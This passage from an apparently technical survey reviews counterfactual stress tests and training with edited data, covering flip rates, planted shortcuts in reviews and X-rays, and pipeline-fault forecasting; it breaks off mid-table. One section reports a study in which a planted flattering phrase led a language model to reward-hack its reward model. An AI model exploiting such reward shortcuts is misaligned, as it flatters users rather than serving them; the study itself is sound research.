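Language models make text edits easy to produce, but they don't always make a minimal edit when asked for one. A model asked to turn a romance review into a horror review might leave in a romance word such as "swoon-worthy", make the criticism harsher or rewrite the whole review in its own style. The table shows how each of these errors distorts a stress test differently, and it also covers label-flipping pairs.

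| What goes wrong | Flip rate after a label-preserving edit | Accuracy on label-flipping pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The requested change doesn't happen | Too low, so false reassurance | Too low, so a false alarm: the old label is still right |
| The correct label changes by accident | Too high, so a false alarm: a good model should flip | (the change is intended) |
| Another attribute changes too | Too high if the model reacts to it, too low if it offsets the intended change | Too high if the attribute usually goes with the new label |
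| The edit adds blur or an odd style | Usually too high | Usually too low |
| The editor considers only the likeliest context | Too low if the model fails on the rarer versions | Depends on which versions are missing |

If an edit meant to flip a label also changes other features, the test can miss a model's reliance on those features. For example, suppose an editor turns a positive review of a romance film into a negative one and also changes the film to a horror film. A classifier that uses only genre, labeling romance positive and horror negative, gets both versions right.

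Performance dropped less on Stammel and colleagues' generated mammograms than on real ones from one scanner. Incomplete edits might explain this, although other differences between the patient groups could also be responsible.

Developers can control for blur and odd style fairly easily by regenerating each input with its nuisance attribute unchanged, then comparing the model's prediction on that version with its prediction on the edited one. For text, this means asking the language model to rewrite a romance review as a romance review. If the two predictions still differ, the rewriting itself is less likely to be the cause.

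The other errors need a person to read a sample of edits and record whether the attribute changed, whether the label survived and what else is different. Even small error rates can matter. Suppose 25% of edits do nothing, 5% accidentally reverse the correct label and the other 70% are perfect. Model A has a true flip rate of 2% and responds to 95% of genuine label changes. Model B has a true flip rate of 4% and responds to only 50% of them. The test reports

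$$\text{A: } 0.70 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 95\% = 6.2\%, \qquad \text{B: } 0.70 \times 4\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 5.3\%.$$

Model A is more stable than model B and performs the task better, but B gets the better score. When a counterfactual accidentally changes the correct label, A changes its prediction to match, and the test counts this as a flip. These cases add more to A's reported flip rate than its real flips do.

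## Experiments in which the misleading association is planted

Researchers can plant the misleading association themselves by writing the rule that puts the nuisance attribute into each input. Running the rule again with the other value gives the true counterfactual. With real X-rays, nobody can compare a generated image with the one that a different scanner would have taken of the same patient. Researchers also choose how strongly the planted attribute correlates with the label in training, and can weaken or reverse that association in the test data, so they know that this change caused any resulting fall in accuracy.

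A limitation of these experiments is that the edit and the shift concern the same attribute by design. Under the conditions of the flip-rate bound, a low flip rate mathematically guarantees stable accuracy, so finding both is unsurprising. The experiments can still show whether a training method works on real networks and whether a test score rises with a known bias. They are weak evidence about a new hospital or website where several attributes change and nobody has a list of them.

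Results can also depend on which cue the researchers plant. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that designers must often choose between shortcuts that people can easily see and more complex ones, which may be harder to remove. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. They advise developers to use the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

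### Words with a meaningless suffix

Veitch and colleagues took 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery and kept the first twenty tokens (words or parts of words) of each. For each review, they randomly set a variable Z to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If Z was 1, they added "xxxxx" to a couple of very common words, so "the" became "thexxxxx". If Z was 0, they added "yyyyy" instead. The label Y was whether the review gave four or five stars.

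They then resampled the reviews so that Y equalled Z in only 30% of them. A classifier that used only the suffixes could get 70% right by predicting the opposite of Z. The data are anti-causal because the stars came before the text, so the matching penalty is the conditional one, which makes predictions independent of Z among reviews with the same label.

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with each penalty at many strengths and then swapped the suffixes in the test reviews. With the conditional penalty, the share of predicted labels that flipped fell to 1.4%. The best result with the marginal penalty, which ignores the label, was 2.8%, and strong versions reduced accuracy. They plot the unpenalised model's flip rate but don't state it, so the improvement can only be estimated.

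The example from Fawkes and Evans showed that the independence condition alone did not guarantee such low flip rates. Perhaps ignoring the suffixes was easier for BERT to learn than using them in ways that cancelled out.

The paper doesn't report accuracy under domain shift for these reviews, but the flip-rate bound limits how much it could change. If the suffix matched the label in 80% of new reviews instead of 30%, accuracy could rise or fall by at most 0.5 × 1.4% = 0.7 points for the model with a 1.4% flip rate, and by at most 1.4 points for the model with a 2.8% flip rate. Both models would be very robust to this shift, and the more accurate one would be the better choice.

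### Sentiment and negation

For a more realistic test, Veitch and colleagues used the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the nuisance attribute, with the star rating as a proxy for it. They set up one anti-causal task and one causal-direction task:

| | Clothing task | Helpfulness task |
|---|---|---|
| Label | whether the product has a "Clothing" tag | whether the review got enough "helpful" votes |
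| Direction | anti-causal: the product shapes the text | causal: readers vote on the text |
| How they planted the association | kept a subset of reviews with the desired association | set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews |
| Training reviews | 157,616 | 58,393 |
| Matching penalty | conditional | marginal |

In training, the label matched the sentiment in 30% of reviews, so clothing reviews and "helpful" reviews were mostly negative. The stress test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones from a list, and negative adjectives with positive ones. The test sets for domain shift varied the association from its training strength to its reverse.

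In each task, the matching penalty made predicted probabilities change less when the adjectives changed, and it gave the best accuracy under domain shift. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the association reversed, and in the helpfulness task it was worse than chance when label and sentiment matched in 80% of reviews. The penalised models were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data, because they no longer used sentiment.

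This experiment is less circular than the suffix experiment, since the edits changed adjectives while the shift concerned star ratings. The helpfulness task also goes beyond Theorem 4.2, which covers only a change in how common a confounder is, and only if the confounder's effect is additive. Changing the association in this task meant changing how many votes a happy review needed to count as helpful, which alters the label's definition.

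However, the results support a claim about training more than one about forecasting. Veitch and colleagues trained many models and measured both kinds of robustness, but they didn't plot one against the other, so a reader can't tell whether the models whose predictions changed least under edits were also the most accurate under domain shift.

Their last experiment used an association that nobody had planted. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may contradict the first, follow from it or do neither. The annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, and often used words like "not" when asked for a contradiction. A model can therefore learn to predict "contradiction" whenever a negation appears.

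An edit test would be awkward here, because deleting a "not" often changes the correct answer. Veitch and colleagues instead divided the examples into six groups, by label and by whether a negation word was present, and measured accuracy in the group where it was lowest. If only the proportions of the groups change, overall accuracy cannot fall below this figure.

The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, with only a small drop in overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve on an unpenalised model. The over-penalised model mentioned earlier, which gave the same answer to every input, came from this experiment and had a worst-group accuracy of zero.

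### When the penalty doesn't match the data

In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made predictions *more* sensitive to changes in sentiment, probably because clothing reviews in the training data were mostly negative. With that imbalance, even a model that used only product words would incur the penalty. A model can reduce the penalty by raising the predicted chance of clothing whenever a review is positive, which means using sentiment directly.

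Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extended the idea to several attributes at once. They proved that no single independence condition is right for every kind of shift, so their method chooses a condition for each attribute according to how that attribute relates to the label. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour was associated with the label and whose rotation was not.

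When the colour association changed, ordinary training scored 30.9%, the best of three methods with a fixed condition scored 50.0%, and the paper's own method scored 70.4%. When only the rotation changed, all five methods scored between 61% and 63%. When both changed, the scores were 25.2%, 39.6% and 54.1%, in the same order. Part of the advantage of the paper's method may come from extra information, since it used recorded attributes while the fixed-condition methods used only domain labels.

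Researchers need to choose the right condition carefully even when they created the association themselves. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the same penalties to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to teach it to give answers people prefer. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of their examples and at the start of the rejected answer in the rest. They trained a language model, Llama-3 8B, against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt.

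| Reward model | Prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

Wang and colleagues' causal diagram called for the marginal penalty, but the diagram did not match how the association arose. They knew which answer was preferred before they decided where to put the phrase, so the label influenced the attribute. The analysis by Kaur and colleagues shows that the conditional penalty is correct in that case. The result is therefore not evidence against matching the penalty to the data.

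The conditional penalty wasn't always better. On film reviews with a planted link between positive ratings and a topic such as music, it reduced accuracy below that of the unpenalised model for all three topics, while the marginal penalty raised accuracy.

### Classifiers with a known amount of bias

Researchers can also plant different amounts of bias in a set of classifiers and check whether a stress test ranks them correctly by bias. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, did this for classifiers that detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. They used a causal image generator to produce 16 versions of each X-ray, covering two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90.

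Let $g(\tilde{x}_i(a))$ be the predicted chance of effusion when patient i's sex and age are set to a. The *counterfactually marginalised* prediction is its average over the versions:

$$\bar{p}_i = E_a\big[g(\tilde{x}_i(a))\big].$$

With ℓ as the loss and $y_i$ as the true diagnosis, there are two ways to measure average performance:

$$R_{\text{CM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(\bar{p}_i, y_i), \qquad R_{\text{IE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i E_a\big[\ell(g(\tilde{x}_i(a)), y_i)\big].$$

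The first, *counterfactual marginal risk*, averages the predictions before computing the loss. The second, *interventional expected risk*, computes the loss for each version and then averages the losses. Suppose a patient with an effusion gets a prediction of 0.9 as a man and 0.5 as a woman. With cross-entropy loss, the first measure gives 0.36 and the second gives 0.40, because averaging the predictions hides some of the disagreement. Other versions of the measure average only the worst half, quarter or tenth of the edits.

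Ibrahim and colleagues also define stability measures that can be computed without diagnoses, including the variance of the predictions across versions, the flip rate, and how well the averaging preserves the ranking of patients.

They created three kinds of bias, each at three strengths. For the first, they added 0.5, 1 or 2 to the log-odds of effusion for every woman, which turns a prediction of 50% into 62%, 73% or 88%. For the second, they dropped 80%, 90% or 95% of the men with effusion and the women without it from the training data. For the third, they linked effusion with old age by removing training images.

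For each of three kinds of bias, three steps lead from the unbiased classifier to the most biased one, making nine steps in total. On the CheXpert dataset, interventional expected risk rose in an average of 8.66 of the nine steps over three runs, while ordinary risk rose in 6.33. A measure that moved up or down at random would rise in 4.5 on average. With classifiers trained and tested on another dataset, MIMIC, interventional expected risk rose in 8.00 steps and ordinary risk in 7.00.

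The next table shows the classifiers trained on CheXpert. The last column comes from an experiment that applied such classifiers to MIMIC.

| Classifier | Ordinary risk, CheXpert | Interventional expected risk, CheXpert | Ordinary risk, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.444 | 0.594 | 0.397 |
| Log-odds +0.5 for women | 0.445 | 0.724 | 0.402 |
| Log-odds +1 | 0.443 | 0.771 | 0.422 |
| Log-odds +2 | 0.502 | 0.919 | 0.508 |
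| Sex bias, 80% dropped | 0.453 | 0.687 | 0.418 |
| Sex bias, 90% | 0.452 | 0.699 | 0.395 |
| Sex bias, 95% | 0.443 | 0.699 | 0.437 |
| Age bias, weakest | 0.494 | 0.750 | 0.416 |
| Age bias, middle | 0.509 | 0.754 | 0.422 |
| Age bias, strongest | 0.512 | 0.758 | 0.402 |

Ordinary risk entirely missed the strongest sex bias, at 0.443 against 0.444 for the unbiased classifier, while interventional expected risk rose from 0.594 to 0.699. The measure was better at detecting a bias than at grading it, though. The three levels of age bias differ by only 0.008. (Some other figures in the paper must be slips. One classifier's worst-case risk is lower than its average over the worst tenth of edits, which is impossible.)

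Ibrahim and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of whether CheXpert scores predict risk on MIMIC, although they did not present the scores as forecasts. Ordinary risk on CheXpert has a Kendall's τ of 0 with ordinary risk on MIMIC, so it does not help rank these ten classifiers. Interventional expected risk has a more encouraging τ of 0.40, but ten classifiers are too few to rule out chance, and τ drops to 0.25 without the most biased one.

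The edits raised the risk of all ten classifiers, but moving to MIMIC lowered it for nine, so the edits did not predict the direction of the change. The two datasets evidently differ in ways that have little to do with sex or age bias.

The paper also compares stability with gaps in AUC between groups of patients. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Seven classifiers, each trained three times, gave 21 gaps for each of sex, race and age. The comparison leaves out the classifiers with added log-odds, because adding a constant for all women doesn't change their ranking relative to each other. Ibrahim and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient in the text. They suggest using stability to estimate bias when diagnoses aren't available.

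The 21 values come from only seven ways of training. Damaging the training data could make a classifier both less stable and less fair, and the edits never changed race, so any correlation with racial gaps would more likely reflect such damage than reliance on race. A gap between groups in one dataset also differs from a loss of accuracy in another.

Ibrahim and colleagues also argue that edited images give more precise estimates for small groups. If 250 of 5,000 patients are over 80, an ordinary estimate of the average prediction for that group uses 250 images, while the counterfactual estimate uses all 5,000, edited so that every patient looks over 80. They show that the second estimate has lower variance if the generator adds little noise.

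But the two averages are equal only if the attribute is unconfounded with everything else that affects the image. Suppose half the patients are old, 30% of old patients and 10% of young ones have an effusion, and the classifier is perfect. The average prediction for old patients is 30%, but making every patient look old without changing the diagnosis gives an average of 20%. So the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of a different quantity. The within-dataset tests avoided this difference by balancing disease across age and sex, but the cross-dataset test kept MIMIC's natural mix of patients.

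Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, planted ten levels of association between effusion and the X-ray view, which depends on whether the patient lay down or stood. As the association strengthened, the share of predictions that changed when the view was edited rose from 11% to 47%. The Spearman correlation between bias level and this share was 0.94. Image flips, shifts and colour changes that didn't alter the view had about the same effect at every bias level, so the biased classifiers weren't just more sensitive to any disturbance.

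The 11% flip rate at the lowest level isn't a clean baseline, because effusion was still nearly twice as common in standing patients (17.9% against 9.9%). The edits may also have altered the disease. In a test of a related version of the generator, another classifier found the original effusion status in only 72.6% of images after a change of view. Neither problem explains the rise to 47%, so the rise is good evidence that the flip rate responds to the planted bias.

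Xing and colleagues added images with edited views to the training data, which cut the flip rate under the strongest bias from 59.3% to 11.5%. They used different generators for training and testing so that a classifier couldn't pass just by adapting to one generator's artifacts. AUC on the available real images showed no clear gain, going from 0.703 to 0.712, and the experiment didn't test the classifier on data from another hospital.

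### The same change in the data from two different causes

Suppose a music streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave, and the share of users with no recorded activity jumps. People may have stopped listening, or a *join*, the step that matches users to their listening records, may have failed and the system filled the gaps with zeros. A failed join is like a label-preserving edit because it changes the input but not the user's chance of leaving.

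In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) planted each of these changes in a real dataset from such a service. They then tried to estimate the model's current F1 score using only labels from an earlier period, since in practice nobody knows who has left until weeks later.

They compared two standard methods. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to old users who resemble the current ones. *Optimal transport*, here a way of estimating performance, pairs current users with old ones and carries over the old labels. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

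| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half of users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption about the cause was right, but did worse than assuming no change when that assumption was wrong. To see why, suppose 10% of users are inactive and 40% of those leave, while 5% of active users leave, so 8.5% leave overall. Later, 55% of users have no recorded activity.

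If those users really are inactive and behave like the earlier inactive ones, 24% of all users will leave. Importance weighting predicts this correctly because it gives inactive users more weight and keeps their 40% rate. Optimal transport carries over the old labels and still predicts 8.5%.

If a failed join has wiped the records of half the active users, 8.5% will leave, as before. In this case optimal transport is right, while importance weighting predicts 24% because it treats the users with wiped records as if they had stopped listening. No method can distinguish the two cases from recorded activity alone, because it is the same in both.

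Leest and colleagues therefore use other records from the data pipeline, such as whether each join succeeded. Their method has four steps:

1. Identify which faults have occurred and how many users they affect.
2. Apply the same faults to old data with known labels.
3. Reweight the old data to match current users on variables that the faults did not touch.
4. Run the model on the result and compare its predictions with the old labels.

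Step 2 is a counterfactual stress test whose edits copy a fault known to have happened. Step 3 accounts for the change in population, as long as people with the same values of the unedited variables still behave the same way.

The tests of the method used six kinds of planted fault on the 12 datasets of the TableShift benchmark and on data about subscribers, trip durations and loan defaults. The differences between populations were real rather than planted. The next table gives the average error in F1, in points out of 100, for faults that caused missing data.

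| Method | TableShift | Subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 4.81 | 11.21 | 2.90 |
| Importance weighting | 3.99 | 9.87 | 3.45 |
| Optimal transport | 12.22 | 15.71 | 4.22 |
| Reweighting only (step 3) | 3.80 | 9.51 | 3.29 |
| Copied faults only (step 2) | 3.95 | 10.23 | 3.08 |
| Both | 2.63 | 6.84 | 3.39 |

Forecasts usually had the lowest error when they both used edits and accounted for who the current users were. This held across datasets, faults and performance measures, with a few exceptions such as loan defaults here.

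The same was true of estimating how much repairing a fault would improve performance. Reweighting reduced the error for every reported combination of dataset, type of fault and measure. An edit can do little harm in one population and a lot in another, so the effect measured on old data isn't a fixed property of the model.

These experiments gave the method accurate information about the planted faults. Leest and colleagues relaxed this condition by planting four faults at once and giving the method information about only some of them. Its errors grew as they hid more faults, but when estimating current performance, it beat importance weighting on every dataset and measure even with information about only one fault.

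They also followed the subscriber model through 12 weeks with five planted faults. In week 9, the method correctly identified the most valuable repair, a fix to the units of monetary data. Without reweighting, the same repair appeared slightly harmful. In week 8, however, the method missed a sharp drop in performance. The share of users who left nearly doubled that week, and the drop occurred even without the planted faults. Its cause remains unknown.

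## Training experiments with label-flipping pairs

Developers can use edited reviews to test a model or add them to its training data. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups added them to the training data and measured accuracy in new domains. These experiments are only indirect evidence on whether a model's score on edited reviews predicts its robustness, because training on the edits could make models more robust even if the score is a poor predictor.

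Nearly all of the experiments also fine-tuned small models such as BERT on a few thousand examples, so their percentages are now only of historical interest. The papers' explanations of why edits help or fail to help remain more relevant. Some of the papers report both edited-test scores and out-of-domain accuracy for the same models, which allows a rough direct check of whether one predicts the other.

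### Human edits against more ordinary reviews

Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents for each revised film review, which took a worker about five minutes. Two workers revised each review, and they mostly changed different words. For example, one might add scare quotes to suggest sarcasm where the other replaced an adjective. On average, both workers changed only 25.5% of the positions that either changed, and 16.2% in the longest reviews.

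The main comparison held the amount of data fixed. One set of models trained on 3,400 original reviews, and the other on 1,700 originals plus their 1,700 revisions. The out-of-domain columns below show mean accuracy across Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets.

| Model | Revised film reviews: originals only | Revised film reviews: with edits | Out of domain: originals only | Out of domain: with edits |
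|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 87.3% | 72.6% | 77.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 48.2% | 91.2% | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Bi-LSTM (a small recurrent network) | 59.6% | 92.0% | 66.4% | 79.2% |
| ELMo (pretrained word features) | 61.1% | 92.0% | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| BERT | 86.1% | 95.1% | 81.5% | 85.8% |

Edits helped in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and domain. Some of the gain probably came from the unbalanced labels in the test sets. When Kaushik and colleagues repeated the comparison on balanced test sets in their follow-up paper, edits still helped every time, but the average gain for four similar models was 4.7 points instead of 8.5.

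The size of the improvement on revised reviews was a poor guide to the size of the improvement elsewhere. ELMo gained 31 points on revised reviews and less than 2 out of domain, while BERT gained 9 and more than 4. Ranking works a little better. Among the five models trained only on originals, accuracy on revised reviews has a Kendall's τ of 0.6 with average out-of-domain accuracy. But ordinary test accuracy has a τ of 0.7, so the revised reviews didn't help to choose between these models. (Five models are too few to separate 0.6 from 0.7, or either from luck.)

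### Why a model uses genre when the opinion is in the text

Kaushik and colleagues offer an explanation based on measurement noise. In the simplest version of their linear-Gaussian model, with every coefficient set to 1,

$$x_1 = z + u_1, \qquad x_2 = z + u_2, \qquad y = x_1 + u_y.$$

For film reviews, z could be the reviewer's taste, $x_1$ the opinion in the text, $x_2$ the genre and y the rating. The variable z and the noise terms $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_y$ are independent, each with variance 1. When $x_1$ is measured without error, least squares gives it a weight of 1 and genre a weight of 0, because genre doesn't help predict the rating once the opinion is known.

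Now suppose the model sees $x_1$ only with an added error of variance s. The weights on opinion and genre become

$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3+2s}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{s}{3+2s}.$$

The weights on opinion and genre are 0.6 and 0.2 at s = 1, and a third each at s = 3. As s grows, the weight on opinion approaches 0 and the weight on genre approaches 0.5. Genre becomes useful because it carries information about taste, and so about the opinion, which the model receives only imprecisely. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network with imperfect features learned from limited data is in much the same position, even though the words of a real review are not blurred.

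If the editor sets the opinion without regard to taste, genre is no longer related to the opinion or the rating, and its weight is 0 however large s is. Editing also removes genre's weight in the anti-causal version, where the reviewer's sentiment shapes the text. Without editing, a model in that version uses genre even when there is no measurement error, because opinion words never reveal the sentiment perfectly.

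The account suggests an experiment in which words in the training data are replaced with random ones. If the words that editors change are like $x_1$, replacing them should make a model rely more on the rest of the text and do worse in new domains. Replacing words in the rest of the text should do less harm out of domain, and might even help. For sentence pairs, the experiment used words that people had marked as deciding the label. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, after replacing all the words of each kind.

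| Task and model | Words replaced in training | Same domain | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, support vector machine | edited | about −11 | −28.7 (Yelp) |
| | unedited | about −10 | +1.5 (Yelp) |
| Film reviews, BERT | edited | −18.4 | −31.4 (Yelp) |
| | unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 (Yelp) |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | marked | −19.7 | −21.3 to −31.5 |
| | unmarked | −6.2 | −2.3 to −5.5 |

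The film-review results are good evidence that the edited words matter most for new domains, because losing them did more damage on Yelp than losing the rest, even though the edited words make up the smaller part of a review. The evidence from sentence pairs is weaker because the experiment used only pairs with at least ten marked words. These pairs often had fewer unmarked words than marked ones, so replacing the marked words destroyed more of the text.

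Noise in the rest of the text rarely helped. The support vector machine's gain of 1.5 points was one of the few exceptions. Such noise reduced BERT's accuracy in new domains on both tasks, though by less than noise in the edited or marked words did. If the unedited words were all irrelevant to the label, hiding them should have barely reduced accuracy in a new domain, so some of them presumably carry useful information.

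### Teaching a model the direction of an edit

When a developer mixes edited reviews into the training data, the model no longer knows which original each one came from. Teney and colleagues designed *gradient supervision* to use that information. Let $x_i$ be a negative review and $x_j$ its positive revision, each as a vector of features from a pretrained encoder, and let f be the model's score for "positive". The gradient $g_i = \nabla_x f(x_i)$ is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. The method adds a loss that compares this direction with that of the edit:

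$$\mathcal{L}_{GS} = 1 - \frac{g_i \cdot (x_j - x_i)}{\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j - x_i \rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the loss is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times this one.

Suppose an input has two features, opinion and genre, and the edit changes only opinion. A model that weights both equally has a gradient at 45 degrees to the edit and a loss of 0.29, while a model that uses only opinion has a loss of 0. Since a decision boundary is perpendicular to the gradient, training on this loss rotates the boundary until it crosses the line from each review to its revision at a right angle.

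The loss also discourages any sensitivity to features that the edit did not change, including useful ones. Penalties used with label-preserving edits, such as restaining tissue slides, discourage sensitivity only to the features that the edit changed.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. The last column shows a control in which the loss used random pairs of examples instead of counterfactual pairs.

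| Task and test set | No edits | Edits mixed in | Edits and gradient supervision | Same loss, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (VQA-CP) | – | 46.0 | 46.8 | – |
| Naming objects (COCO), unseen combinations | 54.8 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Sentiment, Amazon | 78.6 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 47.4 |
| Sentiment, Twitter | 61.0 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Sentiment, Yelp | 82.8 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 57.4 |
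| Inference, trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |

(The COCO row gives mean average precision, and the others give accuracy in per cent. SNLI is an older dataset of the same kind as MNLI, but its first sentences all describe scenes.)

Gradient supervision showed the clearest benefit on sentiment, with gains of 0.8 to 2.3 points over training on the same data without it. On natural language inference, mixing in the edits reduced accuracy and gradient supervision restored it. But using random pairs recovered 3.3 of the 4.4 points, so most of that gain depended little on the direction of the edits. On COCO, random pairs made almost no difference, which is better evidence for the method. But the COCO test images were made with the same object-removal tool as the training edits, so they are closer to a stress test than to a new domain.

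The image-question result is the weakest. VQA-CP rearranges a dataset so that the usual answers to questions with a given opening differ between training and test. Teney and colleagues made counterfactuals by masking the parts of an image that people had looked at and labelling every answer as wrong. They could do this for only about 7% of the training examples. Overall accuracy rose from 46.0% to 46.8%, and the whole gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.5%. Accuracy fell from 15.6% to 15.3% on number questions and from 46.0% to 45.9% on all other questions.

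Teney and colleagues explain in the paper's supplement that such a rise means little, because a model that answers yes or no at random, or always gives the same answer, can exceed 62% on the yes/no questions. They therefore recommend looking separately at the questions that are neither yes/no nor numerical, and on those the new loss made no difference. They also criticise most other groups for choosing their final models on the VQA-CP test set, which defeats the purpose of a test of generalisation and can favour a model that scored well by chance because of its random seed. Most competing methods also use knowledge of how the designers rearranged the data.

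### No gain over ordinary sentence pairs

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT with more pretraining, on three datasets: 1,700 original pairs from the collection of Kaushik and colleagues, those pairs plus their revisions (8,300 in all), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They tested the resulting models on MNLI, which draws on ten varied sources of text.

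Adding the revisions to the 1,700 originals helped just as much as adding the same number of ordinary pairs. The edited dataset contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one, as expected, since most of each revision repeats its original. If a revision takes about as long to write as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for revisions as training data.

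The edits had, however, improved performance on edited test pairs. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, BERT reached 67.1% accuracy on revised pairs after training on the combined 8,300 pairs, against 55.4% after training on 8,300 ordinary ones. A developer who used that 12-point rise to predict results on MNLI would have expected an improvement, but Huang and colleagues found none. The models differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but the training clearly improved a test score without improving accuracy in a new domain.

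Huang and colleagues also used a stress test that appends "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each example, which adds a negation without changing the label. The model trained with revisions did worse on this test than either of the other two models. The researchers suspect that the revisions strengthened a link between negation and contradiction already present in the original pairs.

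### Useful features that the editors leave alone

Joshi and He (2021) confirmed that suspicion in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Contradictions were the largest class among sentences containing a negation in the original data, and their share was even larger in the edited data. Training with the edits reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on the "and false is not true" test from 57.5% to 49.6%.

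Their main explanation for disappointing results is that editors change only some of the features that legitimately determine a label. For example, "The two children are eating something" follows from the premise that a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An editor can make the sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, number words appear equally often with both labels, and a model learns to ignore them.

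A linear model shows when training on label-flipping pairs does more harm than good. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. The robust features have mean $y\mu_r$ and the spurious features have mean $y\mu_s$, where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ have length 1. Every feature has variance 1 given the label. The robust features divide into those the editors change, with mean $y\mu_1$, and those they leave alone, with mean $y\mu_2$. The edited share of the robust signal is $m = \lVert\mu_1\rVert^2$. Each edit reverses the label and moves the mean of the edited features from $y\mu_1$ to $-y\mu_1$.

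In the combined data, the unedited robust features are just as unrelated to the label as the spurious ones. Least squares therefore gives these weights on the edited, unedited and spurious features:

$$w_{\text{ideal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1, \mu_2, 0), \qquad w_{\text{ordinary}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(\mu_1, \mu_2, \mu_s), \qquad w_{\text{edits}} = \tfrac{1}{1+m}(\mu_1, 0, 0).$$

The test domain has no association between the spurious features and the label. Joshi and He define a model's error as the average squared difference between its output and that of the ideal model. For ordinary training the error is 1/6. For training with incomplete edits, they expand the square and get

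$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{1+m} - m.$$

This exceeds 1/6 when $3m^2 - m - 1 < 0$, or $m < (1+\sqrt{13})/6 \approx 0.767$. On this calculation, edits do more harm than good unless they cover at least about 77% of the robust signal.

That threshold is too high, because the calculation leaves out a correlation. Edited and unedited robust features both depend on the label, so they correlate with each other in the test domain. When the expansion includes this, its last term is $2m/(1+m)$ instead of m, and the error is

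$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{1+m} - \frac{2m}{1+m} = \frac{1-m}{2(1+m)},$$

which exceeds 1/6 only when m is below 0.5. Classification accuracy gives the same answer. In the test domain the ordinary model is right with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$ and the edit-trained model with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{m})$, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, and these are equal at m = 0.5.

The accuracies also show how much depends on the new domain:

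| Training | Association as in training | No association | Association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Edits cover all of the robust signal | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Edits cover 60% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Edits cover 25% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Even edits that cover only a quarter of the signal help if the spurious association reverses. All three models trained on edits would pass a test that changed only the spurious features, although their accuracies range from 69% to 84%.

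Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the problem *myopia* and analyse it using the angle between a model's weights and the ideal ones. With the numbers above, their formula also gives a threshold of 0.5. They add two constraints to training. One favours features that predict the label in both the original and the augmented data, and the other keeps the spurious features similar within each pair. They report gains of 1.0% to 5.9% in new domains.

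### One type of edit says little about another

Joshi and He tested the idea on real sentence pairs by sorting the edits into types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, or on 1,400 ordinary pairs. They then measured accuracy on test pairs of each type:

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Number changes | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
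| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

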